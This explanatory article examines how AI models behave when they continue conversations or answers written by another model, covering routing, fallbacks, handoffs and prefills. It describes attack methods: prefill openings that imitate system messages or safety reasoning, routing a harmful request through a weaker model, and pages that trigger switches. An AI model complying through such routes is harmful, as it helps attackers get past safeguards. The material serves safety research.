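# When One AI Model Continues Another's Conversation: Effects on Safety Behaviour

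## How a model comes to continue text it did not write

One language model can take over a conversation from another partway through. The software behind a chatbot may send a user's first three questions to one model and the fourth to another because the first model is busy, has hit a usage limit or has declined to answer. The second model then continues from what the first one wrote. Something similar happens when an AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools) passes an unfinished job to another agent, or when a programmer types the opening words of an answer and leaves the model to finish it. In each case, an author model, or a person in its place, wrote the earlier assistant text, and a continuing model takes over. Inherited context is what the continuing model receives but did not write.

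Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, to keep to their assigned goals and not to deceive or sabotage the people they work for. Inherited context can show an assistant that has already done otherwise, for example by answering a harmful request or beginning to tamper with the work. Ordinary testing does not establish whether the safety behaviour holds from that point on. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that most evaluations assume one fixed model handles the whole interaction.

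### A conversation as one long text

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the answer is complete. For a text $h$ and an answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

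$$p_\theta(y\mid h)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}p_\theta(y_t\mid h,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during a conversation. The formula has no term for who wrote $h$. Each new token also becomes part of the text used to predict the next one, which is part of why the opening words of an answer matter so much.

A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of text. Software joins the turns and begins each with a role tag, which shows whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Anthropic trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns. When the text ends with the tag that opens an assistant turn, the most likely continuation is whatever the assistant in that text would write next.

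The model has no separate memory of having written a turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which other companies' programs call Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program sends the full history with every request. The developer can include assistant turns that Claude didn't write, and the guide's own example includes a greeting that the developer typed. Providers do keep caches, which store calculations on text that a model has already processed, but these only save time and money. One model can't use another's cache, so after a switch the new model has to process the conversation from the beginning, as Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains.

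In a four-turn conversation, a café owner asks model A for a glowing review to post under an invented customer's name, and A writes it. The owner then asks for ten more under ten other names, and the software switches to model B for the fourth turn. B receives the first request after a user tag, the fake review after an assistant tag, the second request after another user tag, and a final assistant tag with nothing after it. The tags don't identify which model wrote the review, so B computes the same probabilities for its reply as it would if it had written the review itself. B might have declined the first request, but the text it receives shows an assistant that agreed.

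Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and on later turns the developer's program can send that reasoning back along with the visible reply. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains which models' reasoning a given model can use. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so the interface leaves it out. An inherited history may therefore contain replies without the reasoning behind them. If A had concluded in its reasoning that the review was placeholder text for a website mock-up, B would inherit the review without that explanation.

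### What training leaves in the weights, and what the context adds

A language model first learns to continue many kinds of text, including text in which people lie, scheme or help with crimes. Developers then narrow this range. In fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations in which the assistant behaves well, adjusting its weights to make the good replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or an automated grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After enough of this training, a model will refuse harmful requests across a wide range of wordings and settings. Such a tendency, stored in the weights, is called a trained disposition.

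A model trained to refuse is very likely to do so after most texts, but the probability still depends on the text. Some providers also run a safety classifier, a separate program that can block a request or cut off an answer even when the model does not refuse.

In what researchers call in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given and continues it, with no change to its weights. If the text gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will supply the French without being told to translate. Most documents continue as they began, so a model trained to predict documents learns to expect this. Chat products depend on this ability because it lets a model keep to a format or tone established earlier in the conversation. But earlier assistant turns also serve as examples of how the assistant behaves, including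 any in which it complied with a bad request.

A toy calculation shows how much a single turn might matter. Treat the model as a mixture of two characters, a careful assistant with a weight of 99% and an obliging one with a weight of 1%. The careful one writes a fake review 2% of the time when asked, the obliging one 90%. On a first request, the chance of a fake review is

$$0.99\times 0.02+0.01\times 0.90\approx 2.9\%.$$

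Adding one fake review to the history raises the weight on the obliging character from 1% to about 31% under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The chance of another fake review rises to roughly 30%, and more such turns would raise it further.

These numbers are invented, and a real network may not work this way at all. But the calculation illustrates how a disposition that is strong against the first step could be weak against the second. In this calculation, the effect depends on treating the fake review as evidence about the character now speaking. A bad turn would be much weaker evidence if training had included many conversations in which a careful assistant finds and corrects a mistake in its own earlier turn, or if the model could recognise that someone else wrote the turn.

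There is direct evidence that models adapt to turns they did not write, at least in style. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) gave models the first five turns of existing dialogues, drawn from everyday conversations, films and radio, had them write the sixth, and compared it with each of the earlier five. The models took on linguistic features of the earlier turns, in ways that depended on which speaker's part they had taken over. This fits the café example, where B takes over A's part. However, the experiment measured only whether models pick up a speaker's way of talking, which is very different from picking up a willingness to cheat.

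### On-policy and off-policy context

Reinforcement learning supplies the vocabulary for stating the problem exactly. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, and for a language model the policy is its set of probabilities for the next output, written $\pi_A$ for model A and $\pi_B$ for model B. A history is on-policy context for B if B produced every assistant turn in it. It is off-policy context if some of the assistant text came from another model, from a person or from an edit. Write $h\sim B$ for a history of the first kind, and $h\sim A$ for one in which A wrote the assistant turns. In both cases B produces the next output, $y\sim\pi_B(\cdot\mid h)$. B's unsafe rate after A's histories is then

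$$R_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim A}\big[\Pr_{y\sim\pi_B(\cdot\mid h)}(y\text{ is unsafe})\big],$$

and $R_{B\to B}$ is the same quantity with $h\sim B$. The central question is the sign and size of the difference

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=R_{A\to B}-R_{B\to B}.$$

A positive difference means that taking over from A makes B less safe than continuing from its own history would, and a negative difference means that it makes B safer.

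The arrows come from Khraishi and colleagues, who built their experiment around this comparison. One model writes every assistant turn except the last, and a second model writes the last. From the second model's score, they subtract the score it gets on the same episode when it writes every turn. They scored answer quality, so a negative difference means the switch was harmful, the reverse of the convention for an unsafe rate.

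$\Delta$ can differ from zero even though B responds to a given text in the same way whoever wrote it, because it depends on which texts B is given. Suppose B agrees to write the first fake review once in a thousand conversations and A agrees half the time. A tester who runs B alone will need about a thousand conversations to find one in which the assistant has already complied. In a product that hands A's conversations to B, the assistant has already complied in half of them. B can therefore have an excellent record on its own histories while its behaviour on A's remains almost unknown.

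For the same reason, a positive $\Delta$ alone does not show that B behaves worse because another model wrote the history. B might behave just as badly after one of its own rare lapses. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would also need histories in which B itself had misbehaved, which are hard to obtain from a well-trained model.

### How inherited context arises

Products and developers' tools create inherited context in at least seven ways.

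- A user picks a different model for the next response, which GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) offers as an option in the company's programming assistant.
- A router, software that chooses a model for each request, sends successive turns to different models; GitHub's picks among Anthropic and OpenAI models by the complexity of the request and by what is available at that moment.
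- In a fallback, a second model automatically retries a request after the first declines or fails, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a version in which the second model picks up a partial answer where a safety classifier cut off the first.
- In an agent handoff, one agent transfers the conversation to another, and under the default settings in OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide for developers, the new agent sees the entire previous history.
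- A compaction summary replaces the older turns of a long conversation so that it still fits the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, as in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.
- A memory file carries notes from one session into later ones, and with Anthropic's *Memory tool* the model itself creates and edits those files.
- A prefill is text that a developer places in the assistant's turn for the model to continue, a feature that Anthropic's interface accepts for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and rejects for all later ones.

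The summary or memory file a model reads is often one it wrote earlier in the work. Such text can be on-policy in the strict sense and still mislead the model, because the model can no longer see the conversation turns the text was based on.

Many switches also move a conversation to a weaker model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that subscribers to its $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are moved automatically to a GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a classifier flags a risky cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 may answer in the same chat, which then stays with Opus 4.8 unless the user switches back. Because this switch happens when something in the conversation looked dangerous, the conversations Opus 4.8 continues are riskier than usual.

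OpenAI has also switched models in the hope of a better answer. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test that sent sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Each switch lasted for one message, and the default model then continued the conversation with the other model's reply in its history.

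The idea that inherited context erodes safety behaviour is therefore a hypothesis to test, and the opposite effect is quite possible. A stronger model may notice and correct earlier mistakes, and a weaker one may follow the example of a well-behaved predecessor. Khraishi and colleagues found effects in both directions on ordinary tasks. In a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the small model GPT-5-nano satisfied all of them about 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

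Developers can also instruct a model to repair the text it continues. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model immediately writes the first few words of an answer and a far larger one continues it, sometimes from the middle of a sentence. If the opening is wrong, its designers instruct the larger model to write one corrective sentence and then give the full answer. Without such instructions, they write, the larger model would treat the fragment as a finished remark and reply to it. A model that inherits a fake review or a half-finished act of sabotage usually has no instruction to look for anything wrong.

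## Switching models inside one conversation

The most thorough study of switching models mid-conversation measured the quality of answers, not their safety. Khraishi and colleagues had a second model take over for the final reply. They tested all 81 ordered pairings of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 72 of these the model changed, and in the other nine a model continued its own conversation.

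### What a switch does to ordinary answers

One of their two tasks, CoQA, tests reading comprehension in conversation. The model receives a passage and then ten questions, some of which only make sense in light of earlier ones, as when a question about where "she" went depends on who "she" is. The score is the F1 of the last answer, a measure of how far its words overlap with those of a reference answer. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

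$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The other task, Multi-IF, has three turns and covers several languages. Each turn adds instructions that a program can check, such as a required keyword or a length limit. A conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all the instructions by the third turn.

Khraishi and colleagues took 200 conversations from each task and averaged the differences between the second model's scores with and without the switch. Comparing scores on the same conversation keeps a few very hard conversations from obscuring the effect of the switch. They used a bootstrap to estimate how much the average might depend on which conversations were chosen. They drew 200 conversations at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average. They did this 1,000 times and used the spread of the averages to get a confidence interval.

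On CoQA, 16 of the 72 switches changed the score at the 95% level, and on Multi-IF 18 did. Chance alone would produce about four on each. The CoQA effects were small and went both ways. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.774 on its own conversations and 0.730 on GPT-5-nano's, while GPT-5-nano rose from 0.689 to 0.731 when it took over from Gemini 3 Flash. On Multi-IF, 16 of the 18 clear effects were improvements, and in 13 of those the model taking over was GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two clear losses came when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano and when Gemini 3 Flash took over from GPT-5-mini, the latter a drop of 6 points. Averaged over all 72 switches, success on Multi-IF rose by about 2 points and F1 on CoQA hardly changed, so switching did not harm quality in general, though its effect depended on the pair of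 models.

The Multi-IF gains should be discounted somewhat, because the score also reflects how well the first model followed the early instructions. Part of GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain may come from Sonnet following those instructions well. CoQA is closer to the problem of inherited misconduct. The passage stays in the conversation, so the second model could check every earlier answer against it. Khraishi and colleagues interpret the scores to mean that the second model sometimes treats those answers as settled instead, and keeps an earlier mistake about, for example, whom a pronoun refers to. If they are right, a model can follow an earlier assistant's error even when the conversation contains the evidence to correct it.

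Most of the variation comes down to two numbers per model. Khraishi and colleagues fitted the effect of each switch with a simple sum:

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mu+\alpha_A+\beta_B+\varepsilon_{A,B}$$

Here a positive $\Delta$ means a better answer. The term $\mu$ is the average effect of switching, $\alpha_A$ is the influence of model A's histories on whichever model follows, $\beta_B$ is model B's response to histories that aren't its own, and $\varepsilon_{A,B}$ is the remainder for that pair. When the researchers predicted each pair from a fit to the others, the sum $\mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B$ explained 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. A company could therefore track two numbers for each model instead of testing every pair, and examine more closely the few pairs that the sum predicts badly.

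A model's influence on its successors was moderately consistent across CoQA and Multi-IF, with a correlation of about 0.6, but its response to other models' histories was much less consistent, with a correlation of about 0.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gained about 2 points on average from other models' histories on CoQA and lost about 2 on Multi-IF. Since a model's response to inherited text carries over so poorly between two harmless tasks, these scores are a weak guide to whether it would keep refusing harmful requests.

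Some of the precautions Khraishi and colleagues recommend would suit a safety test just as well. They suggest recording which model wrote each turn, replaying old conversations through a new model before it takes over, and adding a short instruction at the handoff when a pair of models performs badly.

### The weakest model in the menu

Suppose a chat service offers its newest model alongside an older one that is easier to persuade to answer harmful requests. A user gets a harmful but mediocre answer from the older model, then switches to the newer one and asks for an improvement. The newer model receives a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to help, and it has the skill to write the better answer that the older model couldn't. By this argument, the least secure model in the selector limits the security of the whole service.

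How far that holds depends on two probabilities. Let $p_w$ be the chance that the weak model answers the original request, and $q$ the chance that the strong model, given that answer, goes on to improve it. The detour then works with probability $p_w q$. It beats asking the strong model directly, which works with probability $p_s$, whenever

$$p_w\,q>p_s.$$

In an invented example, $p_w$ is 40% and $p_s$ is 1%. If $q$ is 30%, the detour works 12% of the time, twelve times as often as the direct request. But if the strong model is as strict about the follow-up as about the original request, $q$ is 1% and the detour works only 0.4% of the time, less often than the direct request. The service is exactly as weak as its weakest model only if $q$ is 100%.

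The case for a high $q$ rests mostly on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the assistant's answer, and on scattered demonstrations. No published study appears to measure $q$ for two models offered in the same chat menu. Stronger models sometimes recognise the setup and decline, so the slogan overstates the danger. Still, a $q$ far below 100% could leave a large gap in safety.

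There are also reasons to expect $q$ to fall. With a reasoning model, the text closest to the answer is the model's own reasoning, which may include the observation that the request is harmful. Developers could also train models on conversations that pass between several models, some of which misbehave, so that correcting a bad earlier turn becomes routine. On this view, the weakness is a gap in the training data, and developers could close it without building a model that has stable goals of its own. A more pessimistic view is that models don't automatically become harder to manipulate as they become more capable, since models that handle images have stayed vulnerable to carefully chosen noise as they have improved. The switch experiment can't settle this, even by analogy, because Khraishi and colleagues set reasoning effort to low wherever a model allowed it.

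Claude's apps used to open a new chat when a user chose another model in an existing one, which blocked this route, according to an older Anthropic help page, *How can I change the model version that I’m chatting with?* A user could still paste the old answer into the new chat, but it would be tagged as the user's message, not the assistant's. Users can now change the model at any point in a conversation, with effect from the next response, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Anthropic says people who use Claude in Slack, a workplace messaging service, can also ask it to switch during a conversation. Besides GitHub's programming assistant, a coding tool from the business software company Salesforce lets users change models mid-conversation without losing context, according to Salesforce's *Model Selection*.

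The direction of a switch can also determine how much of the earlier reasoning is kept. In Anthropic's API, a conversation that moves to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning of earlier Claude models, but one that moves away from Fable 5.2 loses Fable's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A strong model that takes over from a weaker one may therefore have access to the weaker model's reasons for agreeing to a request. This might help the stronger model recognise a bad justification, or it might give the model a bad justification for agreeing too.

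Switches also happen when a provider's service fails and software moves the conversation to another provider, sending all or part of the history. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) planted facts early in conversations, simulated a failure and checked whether the second model could still use them. It could in 99.2% of 750 failures when the whole history was forwarded, but almost never when it received only the user's last message. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which sells such software, and they measured memory, not safety, but their comparison shows a trade-off. Forwarding everything spares users from repeating themselves, but it also shows the new model any earlier compliance with harmful requests. Sending only the last message removes that example, along with any warning signs in the user's earlier messages.

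Some experimental systems pass a model's stored internal calculations to the next model instead of text. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that such transfers can substantially weaken refusals. Their result does not carry over to ordinary switches, in which the new model processes the words for itself.

### Claude's fallback after a blocked request

When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, the system can rerun it on a second Claude model without the user choosing the switch. Companies that build on Claude have to turn this fallback on, while in Anthropic's own apps it is on unless the user turns it off. According to Anthropic's developer guide, only a classifier can trigger the fallback, so a refusal that the first model writes itself does not cause a retry.

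Which model takes over depends on the topic. The following rules for the apps come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. "Dual-use" biology means work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

| Topic of the blocked request | From Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
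|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

How much of the first model's answer the second model sees depends partly on whether the developer's program streams the answer, receiving the text piece by piece as the model produces it. With streaming, if a classifier triggers the switch before any text appears, the second model answers the request from the beginning. If the switch happens partway through, the second model continues from the text that has already appeared. Without streaming, the program waits for the complete answer, so the system can discard the unfinished attempt, and the second model starts afresh without seeing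 it.

Claude's fallback most closely resembles a prefill when the response is being streamed. The second model continues an answer that a classifier has just stopped, without access to the first model's reasoning. Anthropic's guide to preserved thinking notes that none of the permitted fallback models can read that reasoning. If the first model had decided to cover only the harmless part of a question, the second would have to infer that from the visible text. Anthropic generally advises developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it after a refusal. The automatic streaming fallback keeps the partial output, which avoids retracting words that a user may already have read.

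A conversation that has fallen back tends to stay with the second model. For about an hour, the system stores a fingerprint of the conversation and the name of the model that answered, and it sends later requests straight to that model. This avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably stop again. Anthropic warns developers that the original model may still return at any time, and when it does, it continues a conversation that includes the second model's text. In the apps, the second model stays until the user switches back.

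Text the user didn't type can trigger a switch, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory, web search results, files and material from connected services. If a nurse asks Claude to summarise a folder of documents, one file about toxins might move the whole conversation to another model. Someone who controls a web page that Claude reads could presumably cause a switch on purpose, and the second model would then have that page in its context.

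*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic reroutes biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 because Opus 5 has less knowledge of biology and so can give less help to a malicious user. The safety of the arrangement therefore doesn't depend on Opus 5 being better at refusing. In the weakest-model argument, the danger comes when the user takes the weaker model's answer back to the stronger one. Anthropic warns that this step may trigger the fallback again if the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers can therefore keep the old answer from reaching Fable, whether or not Fable would refuse. How much protection this gives depends on how often the classifiers detect a dangerous request.

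Fallbacks are uncommon in everyday use but can be frequent in specialised work. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 was released in June 2026, the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from outside Anthropic on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. On tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, the pass rate was 17.6%, a little above the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 achieved on its own. The safeguards picked out certain kinds of task, so the groups aren't comparable, and the difference doesn't show that Opus benefits from inheriting Fable's work. The programming tool Claude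 Code also recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI, by contrast, has switched models to bring in one that it expected to behave better. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. OpenAI put this plan into practice in the test that Nick Turley described in his September 2025 statement, which Willison reproduced.

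Within weeks, OpenAI changed its router to send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when a user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. The aim was to provide help sooner, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). OpenAI had just updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. That figure compares two versions of the default model. It supports the idea that messages were going to a better model than before, but it doesn't show how well that model responds when it takes over a long conversation in which another model has been encouraging a user's delusions. That gap matters because OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations that had begun on other models, according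 to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

Claude's fallback tends to keep the second model in place, whereas ChatGPT's router handed the conversation back after one careful reply. If the pattern from the Multi-IF results held here, that reply might improve what followed, but one good reply might also have little effect after dozens of bad ones. Claude's apps display a notice of the switch and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT gave no such notice, although Turley said that it would name the active model if a user asked.

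It is unclear whether ChatGPT still routes sensitive messages this way in late 2026. In a later announcement, OpenAI describes training ChatGPT itself to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation and to respond more cautiously. A model that can do this has less need for another model to take over, and it may also be better at handling a conversation that another model started.

OpenAI has also used less capable models as fallbacks for dangerous technical requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its programming tool Codex rerouted some requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6, some Codex requests instead wait for an additional safety check. The user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skips this check but still has OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI promises that this check will not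 switch models without telling the user.

### How safe the handoffs are

Neither company appears to have published how often models give unsafe replies after one of these switches. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn conversations. These tests each involved only one model. To estimate the risk of a fallback, a tester would need conversations that a classifier had interrupted, with the first model's text left in place.

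*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* reports how often a larger model has to correct a tiny model's opening when it takes over mid-answer. When the opening was four to eight words long, the correction rate stayed below 3.7–8.4% of queries. The faulty openings were false or incoherent rather than harmful, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a larger model would rescue an answer that had begun to comply with a dangerous request. In a study with 15 participants, people strongly preferred corrections that blended into the answer or joked about the mistake to explicit ones. A product designed around that preference would make it harder for users to notice that one model had corrected another.

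## Answers begun by someone else

When programmers use a prefill, they deliberately make a model finish an answer it did not start. A streamed fallback creates the same situation by chance.

Most prefills are harmless. If a program needs JSON, a structured data format, the developer can begin the answer with the opening brace so that the model skips the chatty introduction. Anthropic's older guide to prefilling also recommends it for keeping a character consistent in role-play. The sample code in DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* begins the answer with the marker that opens a Python code block, so that the model starts writing code immediately. Huawei Cloud suggests the feature for finishing stories and replying to emails.

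An attacker can use the same feature to write the first words of a helpful answer to a harmful request. This requires control over the start of the assistant's turn, but no training or access to the model's weights.

### How often a supplied opening works

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) report the largest study of the problem so far in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 models from six developers, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Their main test set had 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared 23 types of opening, with five variants of each. As a control, they sent every request 115 times with no opening. They counted an answer as a success only if two automated judges both rated it as substantial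 help.

All 50 models were vulnerable. The researchers looked most closely at six large recent ones. With the most effective type of opening for each model, attacks succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. When attackers could use all 23 types, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. The lowest rate was 75%, for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models in a family were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

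Some of these models were weak to begin with. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in the control condition, so a prefill had little left to add. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses a measure that corrects for this. For a request $x$ and an opening $\hat y$, it takes the difference

$$P(\text{comply}\mid x,\hat y)-P(\text{comply}\mid x),$$

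which is the compliance that the opening itself causes.

The highest figures also depend on a very persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an opening that worked only 3% of the time would have a probability of $1-0.97^{115}$, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once in 115 tries. Persistence explains less of the results for a single type of opening, where success on 90% of requests within five tries implies a rate of about 37% per try. A model that takes over one conversation in a product inherits one opening, usually one that nobody designed to cause harm. The rate per try is therefore a better guide to ordinary switches, though even that may be too high.

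Success rates depend heavily on the opening used. Across the six large models, openings that imitated system messages succeeded on an average of 73.7% of requests, and openings with invented citations on 67.5%. General expressions of agreement succeeded on 19.6%, and agreement that named the topic on 47.1%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used the same general opening for every request. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 13% to 20% on one benchmark and from 5% to 10% on another. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, wrote longer openings for each request and got a rate of 90.1% from the same model. The two studies used different judges and procedures, but a developer who tested only the general opening could easily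 conclude that this model was fairly safe.

Reasoning gave partial protection. When Struppek and colleagues placed their openings at the start of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every type of opening available. The model usually explained briefly why it couldn't help and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and supplied the start of the final answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's mathematics scores by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. This may not hinder attackers much, because many harmful requests require facts more than reasoning.

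The researchers then wrote openings that imitated GPT-OSS's safety analysis but concluded that the request was acceptable. These succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the model's mathematics score by only 4.8 points. A similar imitation raised success on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next from about 32% to 54.8%. The protection seems to depend on the model doing the reasoning itself. If the opening already concludes that a request is acceptable, the model may simply act on that conclusion.

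Several of the other reasoning models put the harmful material almost entirely in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks. That is reasonable for open-weight models, whose users can read everything the model writes, but a chat product that hides the reasoning would have shown only the refusal.

### Why the first words matter so much

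Because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, one tiny factor is enough to make it tiny. Training can therefore produce excellent refusal rates by making the first harmful token very unlikely, even if it leaves all the later factors near 1. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$ of $m$ tokens, a prefill of $k$ tokens removes the first $k$ factors, since those tokens are now given, and the rest of the answer has the probability

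$$P(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})=\prod_{t=k+1}^{m}P(h_t\mid x,h_1,\dots,h_{t-1}).$$

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model refuses at the first token 99% of the time. If it does start to comply, it has a 1% chance at each later sentence of turning back. Left to itself, it completes a harmful answer of 20 further sentences in only $0.01\times0.99^{20}$ of cases, or about 0.8%. If an attacker supplies the opening, the chance that it recovers within those 20 sentences is

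$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%,$$

so it completes the answer about 82% of the time. The weights are the same in both cases. A test that only sends ordinary requests measures the 99% and almost never reaches the situations in which the 1% matters.

If the model's chance of turning back at each sentence rose to 10%, its chance of recovering within 20 sentences would rise to 88%. But more than half the time it would still write at least six harmful sentences first, and a late refusal doesn't remove them.

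Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that chat models of that period had much this shape. They took the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and compared each with its base model, the version before safety training. Going through harmful answers one token at a time, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

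$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next, and it is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Far into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted nearly the same text as a model with no safety training. Attacks that prefilled five tokens succeeded 42.1% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and prefilling forty raised the rate to 57.0%.

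An opening written by someone else can also make a model's answers safer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, almost as low as that of a safety-trained model. Developers could use this as a defence by having a well-behaved model write the opening for one that might have been tampered with. *No, of Course I Can!*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that this blocks tampering that affects only the first few tokens of an answer, but fails against tampering that also affects later ones.

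Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the models' training text. People writing example answers don't naturally write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning grades the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise. Its safety training therefore covers on-policy text, but a prefill makes it continue off-policy text.

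Two groups have since looked for the cause in the mathematics of training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of a language model to continue in whatever direction a text has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its idealised form, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each next token of the training answer $y$ a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

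$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c.$$

A base model with this property can already finish a refusal once someone has started it, so training on the later tokens changes it very little. The standard training loss for a token of probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which directly raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is close to 1 for an unlikely first word of a refusal, but only 0.01 for a later word that the model already predicts with 99% confidence. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with small enough training steps, this imbalance persists throughout training and the later predictions stay close to those of the base model.

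Real models fit the assumption only loosely. In measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5, not 0.99, and at 0.5 the push is only halved. They point out that the probability is split among the many equivalent wordings ordinary language offers. Some of the remaining push presumably affects how the model phrases a refusal and does little to strengthen the decision to refuse.

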